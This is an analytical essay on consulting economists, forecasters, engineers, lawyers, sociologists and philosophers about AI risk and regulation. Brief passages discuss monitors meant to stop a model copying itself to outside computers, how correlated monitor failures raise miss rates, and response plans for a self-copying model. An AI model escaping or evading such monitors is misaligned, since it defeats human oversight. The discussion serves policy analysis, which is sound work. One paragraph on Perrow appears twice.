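In *Economists, mobilize*, joelbkr, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, suggests that economists don't take AI seriously enough. The essay compares talking to them about AI with arriving home in March 2020 in mask and gloves and being laughed at by the family. It quotes Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, who thinks there is a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will outdo people at nearly all mental work within a decade. He argues that society has never faced a shock like that, so economists should treat it as urgently as the Second World War or Covid-19.

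The economists in the survey come close to accepting Cunningham's first premise, since they gave a 14 per cent chance to a scenario that arrives sooner and also covers most physical work. However, they doubt that the shock would be unprecedented.

Cunningham has argued that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. More than 80 per cent of it came from the uncertainty of individual economists, who each gave a wide range. About 16 per cent came from disagreement about growth within the same scenario, and only 0.3 per cent from disagreement about how likely each scenario was.

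This is weaker evidence against Cunningham than it looks. The economists thought rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, so disagreement about how likely it was could hardly affect their growth forecasts. A quarter of them gave it less than a 7 per cent chance and a quarter gave it 20 per cent or more, but a gap of that size changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. If they had expected rapid progress to bring growth of 20 per cent a year, the same gap would have changed it by more than two points. Different economists may also have pictured quite different machines by "rapid", as Karger and colleagues acknowledge.

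Economists do reason from past technologies, as many said in their written explanations. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled their forecasts towards the trend. Past technologies took over some tasks and made the remaining human work more valuable. If AI can also do the remaining work, past technologies are a poor guide to how large its effect will eventually be. They are a better guide to how quickly the effect will arrive, because hospitals, courts and factories will still have to change their procedures. Radiologists kept their jobs through a decade of improving software for reasons like these. Economists know more about such delays than AI researchers do.

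The sample also calls for some caution. A summary of the survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, calls the participants "leading economists", but only two came from the list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. Participants were younger, more often European and less often cited than the economists who received invitations. Reweighting the answers by experience and region made little difference.

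Of six policies, the economists expected a government job guarantee to help labour force participation most, but only 14 per cent supported it, while 72 per cent supported retraining. Their advice therefore rested on more than their forecasts. They may have had good reasons for their preference, such as cost, but a minister should not treat it as part of the forecast.

### The economists' statement of July 2026

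On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a short public statement, announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Cunningham organised it. Within days it had nearly 2,000 signatures, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Paul Krugman signed, and so did Tyler Cowen, whose complaint about AI researchers opened this debate in 2023.

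The signatories believe AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of this change and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

The statement names only one risk, large-scale job displacement. It does not mention cyberattacks, engineered diseases, loss of control or extinction, so a government can't cite it as evidence that economists either share or reject the fears of AI risk specialists. It also doesn't represent economists alone. Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that computer scientists and some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed too, and Korinek was on leave from his university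 to work at Anthropic.

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, answered "You must be kidding". He objected to policymakers steering a technology before they understand it, and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. In a Cato Institute podcast he added that job loss is the wrong risk to put first, because people replaced by machines have always found new work, and that the "unknown unknowns" matter more. He also pointed out that economists normally justify regulation by identifying a market failure and explaining how a rule would fix it, and that the statement does neither.

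His complaint about market failure is fair, but economists can identify one in catastrophic risk, since an AI company would bear only a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe. The organisers omitted the clearest economic case for the guardrails they want when they left out that risk.

Cochrane would rather react to problems as they appear, as governments did with aircraft safety. That approach is reasonable for job losses, which officials can observe and partly compensate, but it fails for harm that nobody can undo. He also says that economists are "terrible at understanding completely new technologies". If so, economists' record with older technologies is weak support for his confidence that AI will create more jobs than it destroys.

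The evidence on jobs is so far inconclusive. An August 2026 update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no widespread displacement, but it did find an employment gap of 19 per cent for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study that Karger and colleagues describe found a similar decline among early-career workers, but could not link it strongly to whether their employers had adopted AI. Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI & Tech Brief* that Daron Acemoglu, who signed the statement and has long doubted that AI will do much for productivity, now thinks it will probably displace 10 per cent of jobs within a decade. These views are consistent, because a company can replace workers without producing much more.

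Other critics wanted to know what they would be agreeing to. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, the economics writer Noah Smith asks exactly what the actions are. The economist Brad DeLong, who reposted Smith's essay, suspects that the vagueness serves some faction's agenda. Another non-signer, geekway, rewrote the text in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* to ask for the ability to respond quickly instead of steering in advance. Perhaps so many economists could agree on the statement only because it leaves that choice open.

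### How earlier forecasts turned out

In the 2022 existential risk tournament, AI experts thought extinction from AI far more likely than superforecasters did. The tournament also included questions about nearer-term events, and by 2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

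| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

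Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. These results are far from independent, since one unexpectedly good period for language models could explain them all. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would overstate the odds as about 65 to 1.

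The results also don't show that specialists generally forecast better. Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple prediction of no change. The specialists did worse on clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and clean energy but were closer to the truth only on AI, so their optimism about technology may come from habit as much as from insight.

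The tournament's organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whom to trust about extinction, but they found no clear relation between that accuracy and forecasts of extinction. Debate changed few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried the others were. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. This would apply to confident sceptics too.

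### What forecasters expect now

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a monthly panel of more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In one of its first published findings, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Readers noticed that it had instead asked what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best match in 2030. Someone certain that the share will be 23 per cent should answer 23, even though they expect the slow or moderate scenario to be chosen most often. The institute corrected the wording, and the figure should not be quoted as a probability of rapid progress.

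The panel's responses confirm that the professions have similar views on AI progress. Researchers compared economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs on many questions. They found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, where about 20 would be expected by chance alone.

The panel's expectations for AI have risen since it began. In the spring of 2026, its members again answered a question about how important AI will be in 2040, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average rose from 7.9 to 8.1 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.5 to 7.9. The superforecasters thus moved closer to the experts, the group whose AI forecasts were more accurate in the 2022 tournament.

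The same report gives a median date of 2050 among experts, and 2047 among superforecasters, for AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. These dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. Someone who gave the median expert's answer to every part of the question would therefore reach a 50 per cent chance of arrival only in the late 2050s. They would also see a 20 per cent chance of arrival by 2039, which a government would be ignoring if it planned only for the median date.

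The panel's answer to a shorter-term question suggests that it may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. METR measures that progress by the length of the software tasks a model can complete with 80 per cent success, where length is the time an expert would need. The median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

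### AI systems as forecasters

Governments may soon get many of their forecasts from AI. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that chance could explain the difference in accuracy between several AI systems and superforecasters on its benchmark.

Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers. It added that many of the questions were about things like sports results, and that an AI may merely be copying betting market prices. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

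A later contest avoids the problem of old human forecasts. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, effectively a tie, after leading by 20 points in spring 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual system. De Neufville had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he now thinks it is close. He has a stake in the subject because he has been working with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus scores support his view.

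An official could use AI forecasting systems to get cheap daily estimates of whether a rival country will restrict chip exports or how an upcoming model will score on a security test. The lack of past cases limits their forecasts of human extinction as much as it limits people's. They also learn from what people have written, so their agreement with human experts is not independent evidence.

### What do market prices reveal?

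Investors have money at stake, so some economists look to prices instead of surveys. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online essay that low interest rates showed that markets did not expect transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. In either case, borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings. In a simple version of the standard model,

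*r* ≈ *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*.

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *γ* measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If *γ* is 2, each percentage point of expected growth adds two points to the interest rate, and each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds one.

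In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year bond at a rate of −2.4 per cent after inflation. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors saw no high probability of either explosive growth or elevated existential risk for at least 30 to 50 years. They may not have thought about it. A few people who foresee either outcome can't correct the market by saving less, because it would take millions of them to raise interest rates.

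More recent evidence suggests that investors react to AI, though not as the formula predicts. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

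Read literally, the model implies that the average release reduced expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome could be extinction or an economy so rich that money no longer matters. If the effects of all 30 releases lasted and added up, investors would have cut that yearly chance by nearly 3 points, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI might enrich people who save much of their income, and their savings would push rates down. It might also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, so the falls in rates don't reveal whether investors were pleased or frightened.

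Share prices say even less about extinction. Suppose a bond will pay $100 in 2046 and a share will pay $300, provided that people are alive to collect. If investors come to see a 10 per cent chance of extinction before then, both lose 10 per cent of their value and the share is still worth three times as much as the bond. More generally, if *q* is the chance of extinction and *A* and *B* are what the two assets would be worth if survival were certain,

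(1 − *q*)*A* ÷ (1 − *q*)*B* = *A* ÷ *B*.

The chance of extinction affects the value of shares and bonds equally, so a rise in AI shares relative to bonds can't show that investors consider AI safe. That chance could show up only in the general level of interest rates, and the effect would be tiny. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament put the chance at 3 per cent by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, that would add about 0.04 percentage points to interest rates, less than half the movement around a typical model release.

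In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen suspects that people worried about AI don't, deep down, expect things to turn out so badly, because few of them buy put options, contracts that pay out if share prices fall below a set level. He says they should spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on these options. He was replying to the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a risk that it kills everyone, which would make the winnings worthless. Cowen answers that most disaster scenarios include a period of great alarm when holders could cash in their options.

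His inference fails for anyone with moderate fears. Suppose someone expects a 10 per cent chance of extinction over twenty years, or about 0.5 per cent a year, and thinks half of such disasters would begin with a market crash that left time to spend the winnings. If $5,000 of options would pay $500,000 in such a crash, the protection is worth about $1,250 a year on average. The options also pay out in ordinary crashes, but their price already reflects that. Someone who expected a 50 per cent chance of disaster within five years, usually with a long warning, would find it harder to justify not buying them.

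Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, notes that the investment advice he has heard from people worried about AI safety was mostly to buy, including shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Both they and the optimists expect AI to become very powerful, which matters more to most investors than whether the chance of extinction is 5 or 85 per cent.

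## What do engineering, security, law and the social sciences add?

Economists can estimate the cost of a disaster and forecasters its odds, but few of them know how a particular AI model could cause one. A government weighing an approval law also needs to know who might misuse the model, what a regulator could enforce and whether rival countries would go along with it. People in other fields have studied such questions for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

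### Safety engineering

Safety engineers can judge whether the evidence a company submits is good enough for approval. They start with hazard analysis, listing the outcomes to prevent and working backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause each one. The company then presents its conclusions in a safety case, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes as a set of precise safety claims with the evidence and reasoning for each. Even a poor safety case is useful, because a reader can see which claim lacks support.

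Suppose a company relies on two monitors to stop a model from copying itself to outside computers, and each misses one attempt in 1,000. If they fail independently, both will miss only one attempt in a million. But if the company trained them on similar data, and the second misses one in twenty of the attempts that the first misses, both will miss one in 20,000. An engineer would look for shared weaknesses before accepting the one-in-a-million estimate.

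The method works best with a long record of failures, which a new model doesn't have. Testing only partly fills the gap. After 3,000 tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. Showing a failure rate below one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

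### Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

A test may show that a model can answer hard questions about viruses, but biologists have to judge whether those answers would help a real attacker. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with plenty of money and some trained scientists, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 and infected nobody, partly because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. Textbook facts from a model would have added little to what the sect knew, but help in recognizing that the strain was wrong could have made the attack deadly.

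Researchers can study whether a model helps people make weapons by giving one group of volunteers the model and another group only the internet, then comparing how far each gets with a task. The volunteers must stop well short of making a weapon, so the trial can't show whether they would have managed the last steps. The result also goes out of date when the next model is released.

Specialists can disagree because they have examined different tools. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from RAND. The National Academies mainly studied design tools, such as programs for engineering proteins, and found that these could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. RAND studied general-purpose language models and warned that they were fast approaching expert performance in biology. Both thought that an attacker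 would still need considerable expertise, but the first report suggests continued monitoring and the second suggests acting sooner. The difference between tools also matters for an approval law, because a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss design tools, which usually take much less computing to train than general models.

Security specialists get faster feedback than biologists, since they can try an attack on a copy of a network and see right away whether it works. But they mostly learn about real attackers from the ones who get caught.

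Because the answers change so quickly, Özcan and colleagues want such specialists to do more than "one-off consultations". They suggest that government AI safety institutes copy the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose Scientific Advisory Board regularly reviews advances in chemistry that could affect the treaty. They also suggest that the institutes work with intelligence agencies, which know more about actual plots but can't publish most of what they know. They have no evidence that standing boards give better advice than occasional consultations. Still, a biologist who helps design a test can prevent mistakes that a biologist who sees only the results couldn't fix.

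### Political science and international relations

Political scientists study when countries keep agreements that they could break. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) gives the example of weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention then banned hostile uses of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research. So governments can give up a military technology, but weather modification had never been very effective as a weapon, and few governments think the same of AI.

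*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments that suggest another obstacle. In these climate games, players share the cost of preventing a disaster. Cooperation collapses when they don't know how much prevention will cost, even if they understand the stakes and want to cooperate.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose ten countries would each lose $30 billion in a disaster that they can prevent by spending $100 billion between them. If each pays $10 billion, none has a reason to drop out, because a country that dropped out would save $10 billion but lose $30 billion. Now suppose the sum required is equally likely to be any amount from $50 billion to $150 billion. Each extra $1 billion spent within that range cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This is worth $3 billion to the ten countries together but only $0.3 billion to the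 one that pays, so each prefers to leave the spending to the others.

Nobody knows how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous, so countries that all fear a disaster might still fail to agree on a limit. Diplomats could negotiate one more easily if AI researchers could narrow down where the danger begins. But the players in these games have no spies, trade sanctions or long history with one another, so a minister can't use the results to predict what China would do.

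Political scientists also know something about how AI systems might check one another, the question for which Cowen could name no expert. Constitutions divide power among people who want different things and stand to lose if a rival takes too much. Two copies of the same model may have the same goals and blind spots, so one could be poor at checking the other. Political scientists can suggest which conditions have made checks work among people, but only experiments with AI systems can show whether the same conditions work for them. For now, this is a research topic for political scientists and AI researchers to work on together, and there are no experts on it for ministers to consult.

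### Law

Lawyers can say which parts of an approval law a regulator could enforce. A court would have to guess what a rule that models must be "safe" requires. Requiring companies to run certain tests and keep the results is easy to check, but it encourages them to do nothing more. Some promises are nearly impossible to enforce. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Approval has to come before release because no court can recover a model's weights once a company has published them.

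Liability law determines who pays for harm after it happens. Under a negligence rule, victims must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability they need to show only that its product caused the harm, which is easier for people who can't see inside the company. Causation can be hard to prove under either rule. If criminals used a model to break into a hospital's computers, the company would argue that they could have done it without the model, and the court would need a security specialist to tell it whether that was true. Liability is weakest for the worst disasters, because the damage could far exceed what any company owns and there might be no functioning court to hear the case.

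### Why organisations have accidents

Sociologists and historians of technology study whether companies and regulators will notice danger and act on it. The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve at the plant had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that a signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

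Perrow argued that accidents will eventually happen in systems where parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and trouble spreads faster than people can step in. Extra safety devices can add to the problem because they can fail too. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal installed for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are eventually inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and where failures spread quickly. Large numbers of AI agents working on the same software at machine speed seem to have both features, and a regulator who tested one model by itself would miss them. But Perrow's theory doesn't predict whether an accident will happen next year or in five hundred years. Other researchers have found that some organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, run complicated,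 fast-moving operations with remarkably few accidents. Those crews practise constantly with equipment they know well, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months.

Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a rubber seal failed in cold weather and the space shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people believed they had broken them under pressure. Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights, and each time the engineers had analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable. Every safe return made the next damaged seal look more normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

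An AI company could also come to accept warning signs if its models kept misbehaving in small ways without doing harm. A regulator could guard against this by requiring companies to write down, before a test, which results would stop a release. But Vaughan already knew which fault had mattered. Every large engineering project has oddities, most of them harmless, and her work doesn't show how to identify the dangerous one beforehand.

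### Looking at whole systems

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, applies similar thinking to the rules themselves, and wants regulators to ask how a rule will change everybody's behaviour instead of how risky a given AI system is. Companies may split up or rebrand a product to stay under a threshold, and a model that looks harmless alone may do damage as part of a larger chain of decisions. These are good reasons to watch for developers who stop training just short of the legal limit. Paz also claims that no improvement in risk assessment can make regulation by risk category work, but has no data to support this. Drivers adapt to road rules too, yet deaths per mile have fallen a great deal.

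Mengesha makes a more practical proposal, for a public authority to keep a register of response plans for particular scenarios, such as a model that has copied itself to outside computers but can't improve itself. Company safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and include little about what anyone would do if prevention failed. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans with the authority, which would look for gaps and conflicts between them. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. Nuclear regulators share a vocabulary for classifying incidents, but they developed it over decades of practice that AI regulators don't have. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, which helps them bargain. Mengesha suggests that they post bonds and forfeit them if they fail to act as promised.

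### Philosophy and the values inside a risk estimate

Philosophers can point out the value judgements in a measurement of risk, though they can't make the measurement themselves. Nick Bostrom, whose papers in the early 2000s helped found the study of existential risk, counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp note that this would include a future in which people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. By that definition, a permanent ban on advanced AI might be an existential catastrophe even if it saved everyone's life. A legislator whose adviser says that a policy reduces existential risk should therefore ask what the adviser means by the term.

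Philosophers disagree about whether their training also makes them better judges of right and wrong. Peter Singer argued in the 1970s that it does, because they know the arguments and have time to think them through. Yet philosophers reach very different conclusions. In a survey cited by Cremer and Kemp, fewer than a quarter accepted consequentialism, the view that only an action's consequences make it right or wrong. Experiments by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman also found that the order in which people read moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. A government can trust philosophers to find contradictions in an argument without deferring to them on how much risk to accept.

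Cremer and Kemp, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge centres for this research, think one moral outlook, which they call the techno-utopian approach, has shaped the whole study of existential risk. Its followers believe that a technologically advanced future could contain an enormous amount of happiness, much of it enjoyed by beings who have outgrown human biology, and that protecting this future matters more than almost anything else. According to Cremer and Kemp, most of the researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area and rely heavily on a few very rich donors, and moral philosophers hold the most senior positions.

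Cremer and Kemp argue that this has led to poor risk assessment. Researchers list hazards and ask which could kill everyone, while climate and disaster specialists also ask how exposed and vulnerable people are and what harm the response might do. For AI, that would mean studying the institutions a model could harm as well as the model itself. A model that finds software flaws, for example, is a much greater threat to a hospital that takes months to install repairs than to one that takes days. Researchers' outlook may also affect which remedies they prefer. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* ranks AI as the greatest existential risk of the next hundred years but, by Cremer and Kemp's account, recommends research on making it safe rather than delaying it. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their values openly, study the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of ideal futures, and recruit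 people with different beliefs and backgrounds.

In an online post also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that some people, often senior scholars, had dismissed the criticism by saying that the field was already diverse and that a techno-utopian approach either did not exist or did not dominate. According to Cremer, the same people then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Several funders replied that such criticism would not count against anyone, and one offered to pay for more of it. This was a good response, but researchers may still keep quiet if they believe, even wrongly, that criticism will cost them funding. One reader complained that the paper tried to cover too much, gave too little argument for its claims, and left out the case for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones.

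The last complaint is partly fair, since the paper questions that strategy at length without presenting the best argument for it. The field's narrowness also doesn't show that its warnings are wrong. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, and Shulman and Thornley have since made a case for prevention that doesn't rely on future generations. The criticism is more convincing about remedies, because someone who longs for a high-technology future might reasonably choose different ones from someone content with the present. Part of it is also weaker now than in 2021, when Cremer and Kemp could say that researchers ranked AI highly as a risk because they could tell a more complete story about it. Governments now have real incidents to study as well.

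### The case against consulting more fields

A larger panel often produces vaguer advice. Suppose each member has a 10 per cent chance of objecting to any strongly worded sentence, and one objection is enough to remove it. The sentence will survive a panel of three about 73 per cent of the time and a panel of ten about 35 per cent of the time. In a reply about extreme climate risks, Kemp himself, with Xu and colleagues, calls the UN's climate panel slow and says that its search for consensus tends to lead to "lowest-common-denominator outcomes", though few other bodies have as much legitimacy. Slowness is a bigger problem for AI, because a model may be obsolete before the panel reports on it.

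Newcomers also bring expectations from their own fields. An official used to regulating toys or medicines expects to recall a dangerous product, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. They might also expect a safety feature to stay in place, but Özcan and colleagues report that users can weaken a model's safeguards by training it further, even if they don't mean to.

Both problems are reasons to consult a field only when its expertise could change the decision. A regulator doesn't need a virologist to approve a model with no knowledge of biology. But if a panel leaves out a relevant field, its other members will have to guess at the answers. Without a political scientist, for example, they will guess how rival countries would react.

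### Epistemic trespassing

Advisers from any field may be tempted to make that guess too confidently. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) describes people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another, where they lack the evidence or the skill to interpret it. One of its examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When studies failed to find the effect, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud.

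Trespassing, or judging questions outside one's expertise, is harder to notice when a question needs evidence or skills from two or more fields. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. One example is whether an approval law would prevent a catastrophe, which no single discipline can answer without trespassing.

He considers three excuses that trespassers may give. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, but they would have to know that field quite well to be sure. The second is that their own evidence settles the matter, but then it is surprising that informed people still disagree. The third is that their skills carry over, which happens in some cases but not others. In a 1941 experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted more quickly when the experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. Their knowledge carried over because the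 new task had the same underlying structure as the old one. But Brazilian children who could do sums while selling food in the street could not solve similar ones on paper in a school setting.

Expertise in physics applies to some questions about AI but not others. John Hopfield, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hinton, showed in 1982 that the mathematics of magnetic materials could also describe a type of neural network. His skill transferred because the two problems had the same structure. But physics gave Stephen Hawking no special authority when he warned in 2014 that AI could end the human race, or Michio Kaku when he dismissed chatbots in 2023 as glorified tape recorders.

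Economists can avoid trespassing by making their claims conditional, which Ballantyne allows. Jones is doing economics when he says how much a country should spend if the risk is 1 per cent. But Cowen's claim that existential risk from AI is a distant possibility is partly a judgement about the technology, and his economics doesn't support that part.

AI researchers go beyond their expertise when they move from what a system can do to what society will do with it, as Hinton did in his advice about radiologists. They can also do so in fields closer to their own, such as AI safety. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) warns that computer scientists and engineers are "not automatically AI Safety experts", and suggests that AI safety specialists check what they say about the subject. AI risk specialists likewise need experts in the relevant fields to check their predictions about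 how armies or markets will behave.

Governments can encourage experts to overreach. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) argues that legal and policy systems treat expertise as a "portable credential", and that different fields can use the same word for different ideas. An economist, for example, usually uses "agent" to mean someone who acts for another person and responds to incentives, while an AI researcher may mean a program that carries out tasks. The economist could easily assume that the program will respond to a penalty as an employee would.

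The economics writer Noah Smith objects in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* that somebody has to decide who owns a field, and that insiders usually decide in their own favour. He accuses one school of macroeconomists of praising one another's unrealistic models for decades and then giving bad advice in the financial crisis. Outsiders can also have fresher ideas. When researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make safety gear more comfortable, each group thought of more novel solutions for the other fields than for its own. The study supports letting outsiders propose ideas for insiders to test, since novel solutions aren't always good.

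Smith also mentions the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to explain the Challenger disaster. At a televised hearing, Feynman dipped a piece of the seal's rubber in ice water and showed that it lost its springiness. The astronaut Sally Ride had quietly passed information about the cold rubber to another member of the inquiry, General Donald Kutyna, who steered Feynman towards it. Unlike NASA's employees, Feynman was free to embarrass the agency, but he was right partly because an insider had given the inquiry this information.

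Ballantyne's advice applies here. He suspects that people must trespass to answer most important questions, and suggests they should never do it alone. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassing is justified more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided the trespasser has a good sense of when to defer and to whom.

Advisers on an approval law could each state which claims they are taking from someone else. A tester might say that a model can plan a certain laboratory procedure. A biologist might say that, if the tester is right, this would save a trained attacker six months. An economist might then say that, if the biologist is right, preventing such attacks is worth a month's delay. Mistakes are most likely when one adviser relies on another's claim. For example, the tester may have meant that the model succeeds one time in ten, while the biologist assumed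 that it succeeds every time, and neither will find out unless they talk to each other.

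## What did the Covid-19 pandemic show about relying on one kind of expert?

Cowen's warning about AI rests partly on his view that governments deferred to public-health experts during the pandemic and thought too little about the costs. Britain has since held a public inquiry into how its ministers made their decisions. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, its chair, Baroness Hallett (2025), examined the advice they received between January 2020 and early 2022. Her findings show how a government that relied heavily on scientists used its economists, but they can't show whether Cowen was right about Anthony Fauci, because he was writing about the United States.

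She found that scientists had a much larger formal role than economists, as Cowen would expect. But nobody had shut the economists out; most of the economic analysis that ministers needed did not exist.

### What economic advice did ministers get?

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advises the British government in a crisis. It met 105 times during the pandemic, and more than 350 scientists contributed to its work. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired it with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. They recruited specialists in medicine, epidemiology, virology and behavioural science. SAGE was not responsible for assessing how the virus or the restrictions would affect the economy.

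No similar group of economists existed. Ministers relied on the Treasury, the finance ministry, which had no model of how a pandemic would affect the economy. Clare Lombardelli, its chief economic adviser at the time, told the Inquiry that there was no "ready-made tool kit". The Treasury could estimate some effects of individual measures, such as how many parents would be unable to work if schools closed. It did not estimate how many jobs or how much output would be lost with a lockdown or without one.

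Lombardelli said that too much was unknown, including how people would behave. That was a real difficulty, but Hallett notes that the Treasury never used SAGE's group of behavioural scientists.

The gap mattered in September 2020, when ministers considered a short "circuit breaker" lockdown to stop a second wave. Officials advised the Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, to "push back strongly". They called the proposal "catastrophic" but did not analyse what would happen to the economy without it. Suppose closing businesses for two weeks costs £10 billion. Closing them early saves £10 billion if rising infections would otherwise force a four-week closure later, but wastes £10 billion if infections would have fallen anyway. A minister who knows only the cost of the closure can't tell whether it would save or waste money.

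In October, Boris Johnson, the prime minister, wrote, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis". Officials had discussed an economic version of SAGE in June, but the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, did not pursue it because they thought the Treasury already had the skills. Hallett concludes that this confidence was misplaced. Angela McLean, a senior scientific adviser, had found "very substantial flaws" in one Treasury model, and the Treasury conceded that it should have consulted outside experts more.

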